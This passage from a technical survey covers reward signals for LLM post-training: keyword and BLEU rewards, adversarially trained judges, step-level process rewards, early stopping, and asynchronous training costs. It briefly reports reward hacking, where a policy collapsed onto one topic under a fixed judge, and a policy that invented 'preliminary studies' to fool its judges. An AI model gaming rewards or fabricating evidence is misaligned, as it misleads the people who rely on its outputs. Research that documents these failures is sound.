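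BLEU did much worse in Jiang and colleagues' experiments than in Chang and colleagues'. It finished about 5 points behind the reward model on both Qwen policies and below plain imitation on all three policies. Jiang's team trained on randomly chosen prompts, which had also hurt BLEU in the earlier tests. The two teams also used different references and reward models, so prompt selection may not explain the whole difference. If BLEU works well only on carefully selected prompts, it is less useful than it first appeared.

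Jiang and colleagues sampled five responses to each prompt and found about as much word overlap among them after training with keyword rewards as after training with the reward model. The range of ideas could still have narrowed, since responses can express the same idea in different words.

The checks add very little to training time. With random rewards, which need no evaluation, an update of the 3-billion-parameter policy took 121.56 seconds. It took 122.42 seconds with RLVRR (0.71% longer) and 131.62 seconds with the reward model (8.28% longer). A single BLEU score can be nearly 50 times faster to compute than a reward model's score, but replacing the reward model with either reference-based method shortened the whole update by only 7%, because generating responses and adjusting the weights take up most of the time. The 0.71% excludes a one-time preparation cost of $21.36 for 10,000 prompts,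 which covers GPT-4o-mini's checks and two extra references per prompt.

RLVRR suits explanations and factual answers that should contain certain names, terms or numbers. It also combines easily with training on mathematics. When half of the 10,000 prompts were mathematics problems with an ordinary answer check, the policy did as well on mathematics as one trained only on such problems (51.9% on average) and scored higher on the chat benchmarks (30.7 versus 22.6).

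### Training a judge to recognize references

Sometimes a developer has thousands of good answers but can't say which keywords or features make them good. Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, train a judge to find the difference. In their method, Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), two language models learn side by side:

1. The policy reasons about a prompt and writes an answer.
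2. The judge reads the prompt and the answer, but neither the reasoning nor the reference, and estimates the probability that the answer came from the reference set.
3. GRPO updates the policy with that probability as the reward.
4. The judge trains on a mixture of references and the policy's answers, labelled by origin.

If the mixture is even, an ideal judge would give answer $y$ the probability

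$$D(y \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that a reference answer to prompt $x$ is $y$. Take a multiplication problem with one right answer, which the policy finds a quarter of the time. The right answer gets $1/(1+0.25) = 0.8$ and every wrong one gets 0, so the judge ranks answers just as an answer key would. Once the policy is always right, the judge gives 0.5 and can only guess. Real judges fall short of this ideal, but the formula shows why a judge's declining accuracy can be good news.

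Bou and colleagues first tried three tasks with checkable answers and used the answer checks only to measure progress. The policies had to multiply four-digit numbers, reach a target number by combining three or four others in a line of code (Countdown), and convert a text description of a molecule into its chemical formula. The table gives scores out of 100 with the largest judge listed for each task.

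| Task | Policy and judge size | RAL | GRPO with the answer check | Imitating references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.6B and 4B | 94.9 | 93.8 | 0.5 |
| Countdown | 1.7B and 32B | 87.8 | 85.8 | 44.9 |
| Chemical formulas | 8B and 32B | 81.6 | 67.9 | 94.5 |

On the first two tasks, RAL's lead over the answer check is within the margin of error, and RAL also trained for longer. Its lead is larger on chemical formulas. When all eight answers to a prompt are wrong, GRPO can't learn anything from the answer check, but the judge can still score some wrong answers above others. Imitation did better than both on chemical formulas but failed at multiplication, probably because the references contain only final answers, and a small model can't learn to multiply large numbers without writing out the working.

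The title's claim that only reference samples are used is also slightly too strong, because the judge's prompt for Countdown includes the rules for a valid solution. The judge did not have to infer those rules from examples.

### What happens when the judge stays fixed

In a more open task, the researchers asked the policy to write a plausible research abstract but did not specify a field. All the references were biomedical. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge trained alongside it, the policy came to write almost entirely on biomedical topics, and its abstracts remained varied.

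They repeated the task with Claude Haiku 4.5 as a fixed judge, which compared each generated abstract with a real one and was told that the real ones were biomedical. The policy's reward rose steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 abstracts were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters. The policy had hacked the reward. However, the experiment is not a clean test of fixed against co-trained judges, because the two judges were different models and Haiku gave only a win or a loss, while the Qwen judge gave a probability.

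The last experiment used abstracts of grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health. A 32-billion-parameter policy wrote each abstract from only the title, and a 235-billion-parameter model served as the judge. Biomedical scientists then saw a real and a generated abstract side by side and tried to spot the generated one. They were wrong 55% of the time, compared with 44% for the policy before training and 37% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of three commercial models. The margin of error on the 55% is 9 points, so the human evidence that training helped is fairly weak. The change was clearer with five LLM judges, which were wrong at most 4% of the time before the policy was trained and 35% afterward, though they could still usually spot the generated abstract.

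RAL takes far more computation than a keyword check. In the grant experiment, the judge had to score 1,024 abstracts for each update. It also trained on 3,072 examples per update, except when the researchers' controls skipped its training to keep it from getting too far ahead. On Countdown, the judge was almost 19 times the size of the policy and needed about 4,000 updates to overtake the answer check. Smaller judges did worse, and one with 1.7 billion parameters reached only 71.8. Bou and colleagues give no running times or prices. Developers can discard the judge after training, so using the policy takes no extra computation.

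Unlike BLEU, a learned judge can accept a correct answer that is worded differently from the references. It may still penalize a good answer that doesn't resemble them. Countdown problems often have several solutions, and late in training the judge could still distinguish the policy's solutions from the references, possibly because the policy favoured different ones. RAL therefore suits tasks that have many good examples and a style or structure that is hard to define with rules.

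This kind of reward suits factual writing less well, because an answer can resemble the references without being true. Given the title of a proposal on kidney injury, the trained policy wrote an abstract claiming that "our preliminary studies" had shown a new treatment outperforming an existing drug in mice. The policy had no such studies. Real proposals often report preliminary results, so inventing some made the abstract look more authentic, and it fooled all five LLM judges and most of the scientists who read it.

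## Judging a response before it is finished

The evaluators described so far score complete responses. If a policy makes its first mistake two thirds of the way through a long solution, a single judgment of the whole response doesn't show where the mistake is, and DPO lowers the probability of the correct steps before the mistake along with the mistake itself. Labels on individual steps can limit the correction to the faulty part.

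### What a step is, and how it becomes a preference pair

In a mathematical solution, a step is usually a line or short paragraph that ends in a new statement, such as an equation. Text has no fixed step boundaries, so researchers impose them. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng et al., 2025) splits solutions at blank lines. *Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian et al., 2024) starts each response with "Let's think step by step. Step 1:" so that the policy numbers its steps.

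One of their problems is to find the smallest positive whole number $x$ such that $x + 4609$ and 2104 leave the same remainder when divided by 12. The policy correctly worked out that $x$ must leave the same remainder as −2505. It then added 12 × 210 to get a positive number, but wrote the sum as 30 instead of 15, so it answered 6 when the correct answer is 3.

Lai and colleagues turned such mistakes into preference pairs as follows:

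1. Collect the policy's solutions that end in a wrong answer.
2. Have a person or GPT-4 find the first wrong step.
3. Give the policy the problem and the correct steps before the mistake, and let it finish the solution several times.
4. Take a continuation that reaches the right answer. Its first step becomes the chosen step $s_c$, and the original mistake becomes the rejected step $s_r$.

Both steps follow the same beginning, $s_{<k}$. Training uses the DPO loss with

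$$h = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_c \mid x, s_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_c \mid x, s_{<k})} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_r \mid x, s_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_r \mid x, s_{<k})}$$

where $x$ is now the prompt. The shared steps appear only as context, so the loss doesn't penalize them.

With 5,000 training examples, ordinary DPO raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model from 54.8% to 55.0% on the MATH test, and Step-DPO raised it to 55.8%. A 72-billion-parameter model went from 61.7% to 62.5% with DPO and 64.1% with Step-DPO. The test has 5,000 problems, which gives each score a standard error of about 0.7 points, so Step-DPO's 0.8-point advantage over DPO on the smaller model could be chance. Step-DPO is an offline method because its pairs came from the starting model and stayed fixed. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) notes that Step-DPO also trains on only the first wrong step of each solution, and proposes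 rewards for every step instead.

### A wrong step that reaches the right answer

In a made-up variant of the same solution, the policy writes 27 for the sum instead of 30. The sum is still wrong, but 27 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 12, so the final answer is correct. The table shows how three methods would label it.

| Step | Final-answer check | Completions | Step judge |
|---|---|---|---|
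| $x$ leaves the same remainder as 2104 − 4609 | no label | correct | correct |
| 2104 − 4609 = −2505 | no label | correct | correct |
| −2505 + 12 × 210 = 27 | no label | correct | wrong |
| 27 leaves a remainder of 3, so $x$ = 3 | right answer, full reward | correct | not judged |

The final-answer check rewards the whole response, including the incorrect sum. A competent step judge rejects the sum and stops there, because later steps may depend on the error.

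The completions method gives a model the solution up to a certain step and has it finish the solution eight times. In the version that Zhang and colleagues recommend, the step counts as correct if any of the eight attempts reaches the known answer. Continuing from 27 leads to 3, so the false sum passes. Even the original mistake, 30, would pass if any attempt corrected it. The opposite error occurs on hard problems, where a correct step counts as wrong if all eight attempts fail later. Both errors are possible because the method measures the chance of success from a given step rather than whether the step is true.

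Solutions with correct final answers often contain wrong steps. *ProcessBench* (2024), a test set of solutions that people checked step by step, found at least one wrong step in 3.5% of the correctly answered solutions to GSM8K, a set of easy word problems. The share rose to 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, the hardest set. On harder problems, where reasoning matters most, a policy rewarded only for final answers therefore gets more of its reward from solutions with faulty reasoning.

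### Completions, an LLM judge and people compared

Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba trained process reward models on step labels from different sources and compared how well the models found errors. They labelled the same 860,000 solutions once with completions and once with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge. The human labels came from PRM800K, a public collection of about 264,000 examples. According to *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), which introduced PRM800K, the labellers saw the final answer but no reference solution, because a reference might have biased them towards one way of solving the problem.

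On ProcessBench, a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. If it finds that step in a share $a$ of the flawed solutions and reports no error in a share $b$ of the error-free ones, its score is $F_1 = 2ab/(a+b)$, which is high only if both shares are high. In the second test, Best-of-8, the model scores eight solutions to a problem and succeeds if the one it scores highest has the right final answer.

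| Labels from | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average $F_1$ | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| LLM judge | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

Human labels gave the best error detection with less than a third of the data. Completion labels did best only on the easiest problems. On OlympiadBench, the model trained on them passed 41.3% of the sound solutions, against 97.1% for the model trained on the judge's labels. This would be expected if many correct steps in hard problems had been labelled as errors because no completion succeeded. But a model trained on Math-Shepherd, an older public set of completion labels, passed 93.8% of the sound OlympiadBench solutions and found only 7.4% of the errors, so completion labels can also produce a model that misses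 most errors.

Best-of-8 ranks the three sources in the opposite order. The differences are small, and all three models did worse than a majority vote among the eight answers, which scored 66.2%. Best-of-8 also penalizes good error detection, since a model that rejects the solution containing 27 may end up choosing one with a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues found that several published process reward models gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of responses, which suggests that the models mostly judged the answer. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) reports that adding step labels to a reward model trained on whole answers brought no further gain, but it measured the gain by choosing among finished responses, a test that can also miss better error detection.

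Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions for which the completions and the judge agreed on where the error was, about 40% of the total. Training on these solutions produced a model that detected errors much better than one trained on all the completion labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Agreement is informative because the two methods fail for different reasons. The completion method marks the false sum of 27 as correct however obvious the error is, while a judge that checks the arithmetic should reject it.

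The final 7-billion-parameter model, trained on a larger set filtered in the same way, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, while the much larger judge that helped label its data scored 61.2. On flawed solutions with right answers, the new model found the error 53.9% of the time, compared with 38.2% for the model trained on human labels. However, filtering may remove many hard problems if the methods agree least often on them.

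These results concern label quality. Zhang and colleagues did not train a policy on the labels, and they describe the best use of process reward models in reinforcement learning as unexplored.

### PRIME: step rewards from final answers

In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) estimate that using sampled completions to label the steps of every new response during training would take about ten times as many samples as ordinary training. Their method, PRIME, derives a reward for every token from final answers alone.

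PRIME trains a second language model, $\pi_\phi$, which begins as a copy of the policy. The reward for token $y_t$ is

$$r(y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the response up to that token. The sum of these rewards is the score for the whole response, and training moves $\sigma(\text{score})$ towards 1 for right answers and towards 0 for wrong ones. To fit those labels, $\pi_\phi$ has to raise the probability of tokens that tend to occur in successful responses, and those tokens then earn a higher reward.

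Training repeats these steps:

1. Sample four responses to each of 256 prompts and check the results, by final answer for mathematics and by the share of tests passed for code.
2. Drop the prompts that are too easy or too hard for the policy.
3. Score every token of the remaining responses with $\pi_\phi$, and train $\pi_\phi$ on the results of the checks.
4. Combine the token rewards with the final-answer reward and update the policy.

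The policy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, initially averaged 28.8% on seven math and coding benchmarks. After 240 steps, it averaged 36.9% with final-answer rewards alone and 41.0% with PRIME. Each PRIME step took 28% longer (680 seconds instead of 531), but PRIME reached the same training reward in 40% as many steps, and so in about half the time.

Keeping the second model up to date was important. Cui and colleagues also trained a reward model in advance on 500,000 extra responses and then froze it. At first it was good at telling right responses from wrong ones, but its accuracy fell as the policy changed, while the models trained alongside the policy became more accurate. Surprisingly, training the reward model in advance did not help even when they kept updating it. Starting with a plain copy of the initial policy worked better, perhaps because that model had learned only from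 the policy's own responses.

PRIME's rewards may not identify mistakes very well. Zhang and colleagues tested two published reward models that Cui's team had trained in advance with this method, and both scored about 31 on ProcessBench, below all three models in the table above. The continually updated version could be better, but its training labels also come from final answers, so the solution containing 27 would count as a success. Most false sums lead to wrong answers, so the model can still learn to give them low rewards on average, which may be enough to speed up training.

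Another risk, described in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), is that errors accumulate when a method adds up many imperfect step rewards, and a policy can exploit steps that earn too much. An alternative called PURE assigns the worst step's reward to every step up to that one, so a few overrated steps can't make up for a bad one.

### Stopping weak responses early

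A system can also use the score of an unfinished response to decide whether to finish it. In Best-of-N, a model writes N responses and a reward model picks the best, which wastes computation on responses that start badly. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) starts with more responses than the processor's memory could hold if all of them were finished. Whenever memory is nearly full, the reward model scores the unfinished responses, and the system stops a fixed fraction with the lowest scores. The rest continue until memory fills up again or they are complete.

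Stopping weak responses early works if early scores predict final ones. When Sun and colleagues asked a model how to hack into a bank account, a response that began with a refusal scored 2.92 early on and 8.19 at the end, while one that began to explain the method scored −1.88 and then −0.50. In an example with 1,000 responses, they calculated that stopping every response whose score at 256 tokens was below the eventual winner's would have saved about 85.5% of the tokens. That threshold is known only in hindsight, so the real system stops a fixed fraction of the responses instead.

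When the system stopped half of the responses at each round, it reached the same reward scores on one processor that ordinary Best-of-N needed 16 to 32 processors to reach. GPT-4-Turbo preferred the system's choices to those of Best-of-120 in 66.2% of comparisons on average, compared with 62.9% for Best-of-3840 against the same baseline. The gain was smaller for a model that had already been post-trained, because its responses were shorter and there was less text to cut off.

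Sun and colleagues used the method to answer prompts, but developers also use Best-of-N to produce training data, which early stopping could skew. For example, a model might start 100 responses to a difficult question, 50 direct ones that begin with an answer and 50 careful ones that first examine the question's assumptions. In each group, 20 would turn out excellent. If the reward model gives direct openings higher scores, stopping the lowest-scoring half might remove 10 direct responses and 40 careful ones. If the early score is otherwise unrelated to final quality, 16 excellent direct responses and 4 excellent careful ones would remain.

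Preference pairs made from the finished responses will seldom include a winner with a careful opening. If developers also label the stopped responses as rejected, training will lower the probability of 16 careful responses that would have been excellent. The next version of the policy will then write fewer careful openings, and the gap in the data will grow. This skew is a prediction that developers could test by letting a random sample of the stopped responses finish and counting how many would have won.

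Sun and colleagues acknowledge that reward models normally learn from complete responses and that early scores predict final ones better for some prompts than for others. They suggest training reward models to predict the expected final score from an unfinished response. Completions estimate something very similar, so although they are a poor way to judge whether a step is true, they are a sensible way to decide whether a response is worth finishing.

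### Step judges for long reasoning in 2026

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a 9.2% improvement over a standard process reward model on ProcessBench under the same training conditions. The 2025 model from Zhang and colleagues still had the best overall result, which the paper attributes to that model's large amount of additional step-level training data.

*LeanPRM* (2026) takes its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Each step must first be translated into Lean's language, which can introduce errors. In one case, the mathematics was sound, but the step was labeled wrongly because the translation named a theorem in a form that the installed library did not accept. As training went on, the verifier also flagged steps earlier than ProcessBench's human labels more often, with 158, 236 and 379 early flags at three successive points. The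 paper suggests this may be because its labels mark any unjustified step, while ProcessBench marks only those that affect the solution's validity, but it has not tested this explanation.

*ProcessThinker* (2026) trained a policy to reason about videos, rewarding each step by how often the policy could reach a correct answer from there. The policy averaged 59.7% on four benchmarks with step rewards alone, but 57.9% when a final-answer reward was added. PRIME had benefited from combining the two, so whether combining them helps seems to depend on the task or the type of step reward.

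In *Does the Model Use What It Cites?* (2026), process rewards appeared to improve how precisely the policy located evidence in a video, by 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1. But repeating the run without process rewards, using a different random seed, changed the result by 0.015, so such a small improvement may be due to chance. At full weight, step-level rewards destabilized training and gave the lowest accuracy of all the variants, while at a weight of 0.3 training was stable.

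### Step judges for agents

An agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a search engine. In *ToolPRMBench* (2026), a step is one tool call, judged given the earlier calls and their results. Such steps are harder to judge than steps in algebra, because a search that finds nothing may still have been worth trying. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) reports that LLM judges label too many steps as good and struggle to tell harmless exploration from mistakes. Weaker agents sometimes had a higher share of correct steps because they gave up before their errors could lead to more. Step scores still added useful information to outcome scores when the researchers used both to choose among finished attempts.

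*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) uses step scores in online DPO. Because the model that assigns these scores learned from the previous policy's attempts, the method keeps each new policy close to the previous one so that the scores stay accurate.

*PRO-Step* (2026) builds step-level preference pairs for agents that search for information before answering. Its LLM judge agreed with the researchers on 84% of step labels in 50 attempts. In a separate check against a frontier model, Cohen's kappa was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for reasoning steps, though reasoning made up 10% of that sample. Answers make up 37.7% of the chosen steps in the pairs and 21.7% of the rejected ones, while searches make up 61.9% and 74.1%. Training on the pairs may therefore teach the agent to stop searching sooner, which helps if it used to search too much but hurts on questions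 that need another search.

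## What judging during training costs in time and computing power

Judging during training can delay the policy's next update, and it occupies processors that could otherwise run the policy. The added time and computing power depend on how many verdicts each training step needs and how much text the judge generates for each, relative to how much the policy generates.

### The time of one training step

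In the simplest arrangement, the same machines generate a batch of responses, judge it and then update the policy. If these stages take $G$, $J$ and $U$ seconds, the whole step takes

$$T_{\text{synchronous}} = G + J + U$$

Developers can also give each stage its own machines and run all three at once. While one group of machines updates the policy on one batch, another judges the next batch and a third generates the one after that. The time between updates is then the time of the slowest stage:

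$$T_{\text{pipelined}} = \max(G, J, U)$$

Suppose eight machines take 80 seconds to generate a batch, 20 to judge it and 20 to update the policy. For 40 of the 80 seconds, nearly all the machines have finished and are waiting for a few long responses. Judging and updating would each take twice as long with only four machines.

| Arrangement | Machines for generation, judging and update | Seconds for each stage | Seconds between updates | Machine-seconds per update |
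|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage after another | the same 8 for all | 80, 20, 20 | 120 | 960 |
| Pipelined | 8, 2 and 2 | 80, 80, 80 | 80 | 960 |
| Pipelined, no waiting in generation | 4, 2 and 2 | 80, 80, 80 | 80 | 640 |

With 12 machines, the pipeline is 1.5 times as fast but uses 1.5 times as many machines, so each update takes the same computing power. Only the setup in the last row saves computing power, because machines that finish early start on new prompts instead of waiting.

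Each response also takes longer to affect the policy in a pipeline. Without one, the update that uses a response is complete 120 seconds after generation starts. In the pipeline, the response passes through three stages of 80 seconds each, and two other policy updates happen before the one that uses it. The response's staleness is therefore 2 instead of 0, and a long response that overruns its batch is even staler.

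### Why generation usually takes longest

A language model can read a finished text in parallel but writes one token at a time. A reward model processes each complete response only once, which takes far less time than writing it, as Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) explain in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*. In the RLVRR experiments, the reward model added about 8% to each update. Judging individual steps takes more time and computing power, because the evaluator may have to run many times per response.

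Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *DORA* that generation takes 50% to 80% of the time of a training step. Much of that time is spent waiting for the longest responses. In mathematics and coding, the longest 1% of responses are more than ten times as long as the median, and a synchronous step can't end until every response is finished. Extra machines don't shorten this wait, because the speed of generating a single response depends mainly on how fast a processor can read from its memory.

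### Counting the verdicts

For $n$ responses to a prompt, a pointwise judge gives $n$ scores. A pairwise judge makes $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons, or $n(n-1)$ if it judges each pair in both orders to reduce position bias.

| Responses per prompt | Pointwise | Pairwise | Pairwise, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 8 | 8 | 28 | 56 |
| 16 | 16 | 120 | 240 |

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, give a rare account of the time and computing power a reasoning judge requires. They trained policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO, sampling eight responses per prompt. The policy ran on four machines with eight graphics processors (GPUs) each, and the judge, which reasons in writing before scoring, ran on four more such machines. A run of 1,200 updates took about 120 hours, or six minutes per update, and used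 about 7,680 GPU-hours, half of them for the judge. Training a reasoning judge beforehand took roughly 800 to 1,500 more GPU-hours, based on the times they report for its two stages.

On the same hardware, training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long as training with a judge that scores responses one at a time. At that rate, a run of 1,200 updates would take a month, and Liu and colleagues did not attempt larger pairwise experiments. Going from 8 verdicts to 28 multiplies the calls to the judge by only 3.5, which can't explain the whole slowdown. Perhaps the judge saw each pair in both orders, or took longer to compare two responses than to score one.

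### When judging is the bottleneck

The judge's written reasoning affects time and computing power more than the number of verdicts does. An 8-billion-parameter judge from the same experiments wrote an average of 982 tokens per score at its highest reasoning effort, 200 at medium effort and 43 at low effort. Shorter reasoning also made it less accurate.

The next table lists these figures beside two average response lengths from *Part II* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a report on the ROLL Flash training system. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model wrote about 2,000 tokens per response, and a version that reasons at length wrote about 11,000. The table is based on the assumptions that the judge writes as much for a comparison as for a score and that each prompt has eight responses.

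| Evaluator | Tokens it writes per response | Compared with a 2,000-token response | Compared with an 11,000-token response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | none | 0% | 0% |
| Pointwise judge, low effort | 43 | 2% | 0.4% |
| Pointwise judge, high effort | 982 | 49% | 9% |
| Pairwise judge, high effort | about 3,400 | 172% | 31% |
| Pairwise judge, high effort, both orders | about 6,900 | 344% | 62% |

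When responses are short, a pairwise reasoning judge generates more tokens than the policy, and judging is probably the slowest stage. When responses contain long reasoning, generating them takes most of the time, and a pointwise judge adds little time even at high effort. A judge much larger than the policy, such as the one in Online AI Feedback, needs more computation per token, so judging can become the bottleneck even when the judge generates fewer tokens.

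### Reading a response while the policy writes it

Starting the evaluator earlier removes some delays. *OPPO* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) sends the policy's text to the reward model in chunks, so the reward model processes one chunk while the policy generates the next. Unlike in the early stopping that Sun and colleagues tested, the reward model scores a response only after processing all of it, so the overlap doesn't change the score.

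OPPO also starts a few more prompts than each step needs. Each update uses the first responses to finish, and the unfinished ones carry over to the next step. About 78% of responses were used in the step in which they began, 20% were used one step later, and about 1% were used later than that.

Yan and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO) to train policies to answer Stack Exchange questions. PPO is an older algorithm related to GRPO that trains an extra model to predict rewards. They measured how many minutes each version took to reach the same reward.

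| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO in the TRL library | 4,200 | 13,000 |
| Early reading only | 3,500 | 10,000 |
| Carrying over long responses only | 2,700 | 6,300 |
| Both | 2,300 | 5,200 |

Carrying over long responses saved much more time than having the reward model start reading early, so the runs had lost more time waiting for long responses than waiting for the reward model. The faster training did not lower quality. The smaller policy averaged 64.7% accuracy on five benchmarks with OPPO and 64.2% without it, and the larger policy's average was almost identical with and without it.

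OPPO was 1.8 to 2.8 times as fast as TRL across all the tasks tested, but TRL is a slow baseline. In a separate comparison on identical hardware, a training step took 100 seconds with OPPO and 110 with AReaL, a system that allows training on responses from earlier versions of the model.

Early reading would help less with a reasoning judge, which spends most of its time generating text and can't assess the whole response until the policy has finished it. It would also help less with pairwise judging, because the judge reads the two responses in sequence and can't make much progress on the second until the first is complete.

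A simpler change is to judge each response as soon as it is finished, without waiting for the whole batch. ROLL Flash does this, and in one test it cut average generation time per step from 125 seconds to 37. Part of that gain came from running 16 extra prompts and stopping generation once there were enough usable responses. Hu and colleagues warn that dropping unfinished responses removes the longest chains of reasoning and distorts the group averages in GRPO.

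Another option, from *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025), is to overlap generation and training while keeping every response strictly on-policy, so the reported gains come without added staleness.

### Training on responses from an older policy

Asynchronous training lets the policy update on older responses while other machines generate new ones. *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch et al., 2024) applied this to preference training, and larger systems followed. Lambert points out that it could also make a run easier to spread over several data centres, because the machines would need to exchange weights less often.

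Lu and colleagues derive upper bounds on the time per step that show where the gain comes from. Let $W$ be the time that a step would take if every machine were always busy, $L$ the time needed for the longest response, and $\alpha$ the largest number of updates by which a response may lag. With the best division of machines,

$$T_{\text{synchronous}} \le W + L, \qquad T_{\text{asynchronous}} \le W + \frac{L}{\alpha + 1}$$

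In the invented example, $W$ is 80 seconds if it includes judging, and $L$ is 40. Letting responses lag by one update lowers the bound from 120 seconds to 100. A lag of two lowers it to 93 and a lag of eight to 84, so most of the gain comes from the first few updates of lag.

ROLL Flash reports that on 40 GPUs, a lag of one update raised throughput by 28% and a lag of two raised it by 64%, while longer lags gave no further gain. When the same GPUs were divided less suitably between generation and training, the gain never exceeded 25%. On 128 GPUs, asynchronous training processed up to 2.24 times as many responses as plain synchronous training, though the synchronous version also lacked ROLL Flash's other scheduling improvements.

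Systems differ in how they handle a long response when the policy changes before the response is finished. One design switches to the new weights partway through, so different versions of the policy generate different parts of the response. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that this design needed less computation than an older asynchronous design to reach about the same final performance. DORA instead keeps several versions of the policy running, so that each response finishes under the version that began it. This made generation up to 8.2 times as fast, but training as a whole at most 2.12 times as fast, because the other stages still take time.

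*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that GRPO can't compute an advantage until every response in the group is finished, so responses that finish early grow stale before the last one is done.

### How much staleness is too much

Findings differ on how far responses can lag before quality suffers. Lu and colleagues found that lags of two and eight updates gave about the same accuracy as synchronous training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* found a maximum lag of eight best, and *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) reported stable training when generators received new weights every one to four updates. But in a test by Yan and colleagues, a lag of five slowed learning and left the policy with a lower reward.

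Part of the disagreement may arise because the number of updates is a poor measure of how much a policy has changed. A large learning rate can move it further in two updates than a small one does in ten. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied both the learning rate $\eta$ and the number of updates $S$ between refreshes of the generating policy. In small Llama models, training stayed stable as long as the product $S\eta$ was below a roughly constant limit. A developer who doubles the refresh interval should therefore halve the learning rate. (The safe interval also depends on the task, as Lanchantin and colleagues found when they compared chat with mathematics.)

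Song and colleagues also found that runs above the limit collapsed after a time proportional to $1/\eta$. If a run collapses after 400 updates, halving the learning rate while staying above the limit would delay the collapse to about 800. A test of 500 updates would then end before the collapse, so developers need to test a setting for as long as they intend to use it.

### Why stale responses destabilise training

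A policy that trains on an older version's responses sees them in the wrong proportions, because it would now write some more often and others less. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each response the weight

$$w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}$$

where $\mu$ is the version that wrote it. The weight is a product of one ratio for every token, so small changes accumulate. If the new policy makes each token of a 500-token response 1% more probable, the weight is about 145. If it makes each token 1% less probable, the weight is about 0.007.

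Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, measure the result by the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted responses that would give an equally reliable average:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Suppose seven responses in a batch of eight have a weight of 1 and the other has a weight of 8. The effective sample size is $15^2/71$, or about 3.2, so the batch is only about as reliable as a batch of three. In their experiments, the effective sample size collapsed shortly before training did. At a lag of 10 updates, this happened even when they capped every weight at 8, which had delayed collapse longer than the other caps and filters they tried.

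Variance Controlled Policy Optimization (VCPO) keeps the cap and adds two corrections. When the effective sample size falls, VCPO lowers the learning rate in proportion to the square root of that size. In the example, the rate drops to about 63% of its normal value if fresh responses would have had equal weights.

VCPO also changes the average that it subtracts from each reward. GRPO subtracts the plain average of the group. VCPO subtracts

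$$b = \frac{\sum_i w_i^2\, \lVert g_i \rVert^2\, r_i}{\sum_i w_i^2\, \lVert g_i \rVert^2}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward and $\lVert g_i \rVert$ measures how strongly response $i$ would change the policy's weights. Let the heavily weighted response earn a reward of 1 and the others 0, with equal $\lVert g_i \rVert$ for all. The plain average is 0.125, so the heavy response pushes the policy with a strength of $8 \times 0.875 = 7$. With VCPO, $b$ is 0.90 and the push shrinks to about 0.8. One stale response can no longer dominate the update.

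The table compares VCPO with synchronous training on an arithmetic puzzle, competition mathematics, and harder mathematics problems for which the policy could use tools.

| Task | Synchronous: accuracy | GPU-hours | VCPO: lag | Accuracy | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 38.4% | 143.2 | 10 | 41.9% | 89.6 |
| MATH-500 | 72.0% | 134.4 | 10 | 71.6% | 92.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 26.7% | 420.2 | 2 | 27.8% | 168.9 |

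Huang and colleagues describe the last result as a 2.5-fold speedup. VCPO used 1.8 times fewer GPU-hours per update, and the rest of the speedup came from needing 220 updates where the synchronous run had 300. With only one run of each, it's unclear whether VCPO would need fewer updates again. Training also stayed stable at a lag of 128 updates, but this has little practical use because the speedup had already levelled off by a lag of 10.

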